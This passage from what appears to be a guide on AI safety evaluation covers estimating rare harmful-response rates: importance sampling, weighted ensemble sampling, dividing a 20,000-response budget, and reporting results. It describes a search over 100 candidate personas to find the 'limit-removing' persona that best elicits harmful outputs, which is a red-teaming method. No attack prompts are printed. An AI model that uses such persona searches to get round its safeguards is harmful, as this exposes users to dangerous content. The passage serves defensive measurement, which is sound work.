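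Their results also show how importance sampling can fail. For one target, the amplified model's failures included none of the ordinary model's failing programs. Weighting the amplified failures gave an estimate that was only 1.3% of the directly counted rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. An evaluator without the direct count would have had no reason to doubt this estimate. The fitted line came much closer, at 1.3 times the directly counted rate. Importance sampling was more accurate than the fitted line when the amplified failures covered nearly all of the ordinary model's failures, so it makes sense to calculate both and to distrust the result if they differ widely.

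In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once from the original model, without using the unsafe model. They pause at intervals to copy some of the partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others, adjusting each answer's weight so that the estimate stays unbiased. This method also needs access to the model's internal activations.

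### A plan for 20,000 responses

For the invented deployment, an evaluator could divide the budget as follows.

| Stage | Responses | Source of the personas |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2,000 | 500 from each of the four groups in traffic |
| Search | 3,000 | 100 candidate personas, 30 tries each |
| Retest | 1,000 | The highest-scoring persona, on fresh requests |
| Average | 14,000 | Traffic, with more draws where harm is likely or traffic is heavy |

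With the best split, the 14,000 draws estimate the average with a relative standard error of about 39%. Using all 20,000 draws for a random sample would give an error of 67%, so the evaluator gets a more precise estimate and can also run a search. The 14,000 responses would contain about 34 harmful ones, 30 from the limit-removing personas and 4 from the companions and characters. In nearly nine out of ten such samples, none would come from the plain assistant or the professional roles.

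The search reduces the average's accuracy only modestly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Dropping the search and retest and adding their 4,000 responses to the average would reduce its error from 39% to 34%. Doubling the search and retest to 8,000 responses within the same budget would raise the error to 46%. A developer worried mainly about weapon instructions should probably accept that larger error, while one worried mainly about bad refund advice could reasonably make the search smaller.

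Suppose the highest-scoring persona gives 300 harmful responses in its 1,000 fresh trials. The 95% interval for its rate is about 27% to 33%. With 400 trials, the interval would be about 25.5% to 34.5%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The other 600 trials could be used to test 20 more candidates.

Thirty tries per persona are usually enough to find the worst one if its rate is far above the others. If its true rate is 30% and the other 99 personas have rates of 5%, it will get the highest score more than nine times in ten. If its true rate is only 10%, the search will usually pick one of the others. The evaluator could improve the odds by giving each persona ten tries first, then using the remaining 2,000 on the most promising ones, as the bandit rules for persona search do.

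The pilot is the weakest part of the plan. About 25 of the 500 responses from the limit-removing personas should be harmful. But the companions and characters have a rate of 0.001, so their 500 draws contain no harmful responses 61% of the time, and the two safer groups almost never produce any. In about 60% of pilots, all the harm appears in the limit-removing group. If the evaluator applied Neyman allocation to those results without adjustment, that group would get all 14,000 draws and the others none. The estimate would then average about 0.00005, missing 55% of the harm.

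Adding a small constant to every pilot count is the usual fix, but it doesn't work well here. Adding half a failure to each count makes the three groups without failures look equally dangerous, so the allocation ends up close to proportional to traffic. The table compares some ways to divide the 14,000 draws after such a pilot.

| How the evaluator divides the draws | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
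| Neyman allocation with the true rates | 39% |
| Neyman allocation, with the companions' rate guessed ten times too low | 44% |
| Equal numbers for all four groups | 45% |
| At least 2,800 for each group, the rest to the limit-removing personas | 50% |
| Neyman allocation after adding half a failure to each pilot count | 63% |

Rates from an earlier model are therefore more useful than this pilot, even if one of them is wrong by a factor of ten. Without earlier data, the evaluator could skip the pilot and divide 16,000 draws equally, which would give an error of about 42%. A small pilot is still worth running to check that the judge works and the prompts load correctly, but it can't show which of the safer groups is more dangerous.

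Adding the pilot's responses to the final sample would lower the error from 39% to about 37% with the best split, but it would also introduce a small bias if the pilot had decided the allocation. A group that by chance showed less harm in the pilot would get fewer new draws, so its pilot results would count for more in its estimate. Using only the 14,000 later draws avoids this bias.

If the search finds a feature that dangerous companions share, the evaluator should put companions with that feature in a separate group before drawing the 14,000. If the feature is rare in traffic, the developer may have few suitable conversations to draw from, and replaying the same ones repeatedly would provide less information than the formulas assume.

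### What to report

A report should give the average and the highest rate found separately, because a combined score hides how much weight each has. A reader who wants a figure in between can use the tail average, or recalculate the average with a chosen share of use that might move to the worst persona. The table lists what else a reader needs, with example entries for the plan above.

| Item | Example |
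|---|---|
| Traffic-weighted average | 0.00011 harmful responses per response, with a relative standard error of 39% |
| Traffic window | Responses from 1 to 28 September 2026, excluding customers who don't allow logging |
| Sampling | Traffic share, draws and harmful responses for each group, and the largest weight |
| Highest rate found | 30% on 1,000 fresh dangerous requests, with a 95% interval of 27% to 33% |
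| Persona set | Prompts under 200 words that the usage policy allows |
| Search effort | One campaign of 100 personas with 30 tries each, and the result of as many tries with no persona |
| Judge | Model and version, instructions, cutoff for harm, and error rates against human labels |

The two rates in this example come from different mixes of requests. The average is based on what each persona's users actually ask, while the 30% is an attack success rate based only on dangerous requests. Dividing one by the other would exaggerate the persona's effect. To compare the persona with ordinary use, the evaluator would have to send the same dangerous requests to the model without the persona.

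The traffic window matters because the average describes only the traffic the evaluator sampled. Williams and colleagues say the same of their own forecasts. If the evaluator publishes each group's rate and traffic share, others can update the average when traffic shifts.

The evaluator should report how many tries the search made, especially when it found nothing, along with the results of any positive control. The evaluator should also state whether anyone has seen the worst persona in real traffic. If nobody has, the developer can still watch for similar prompts after release.
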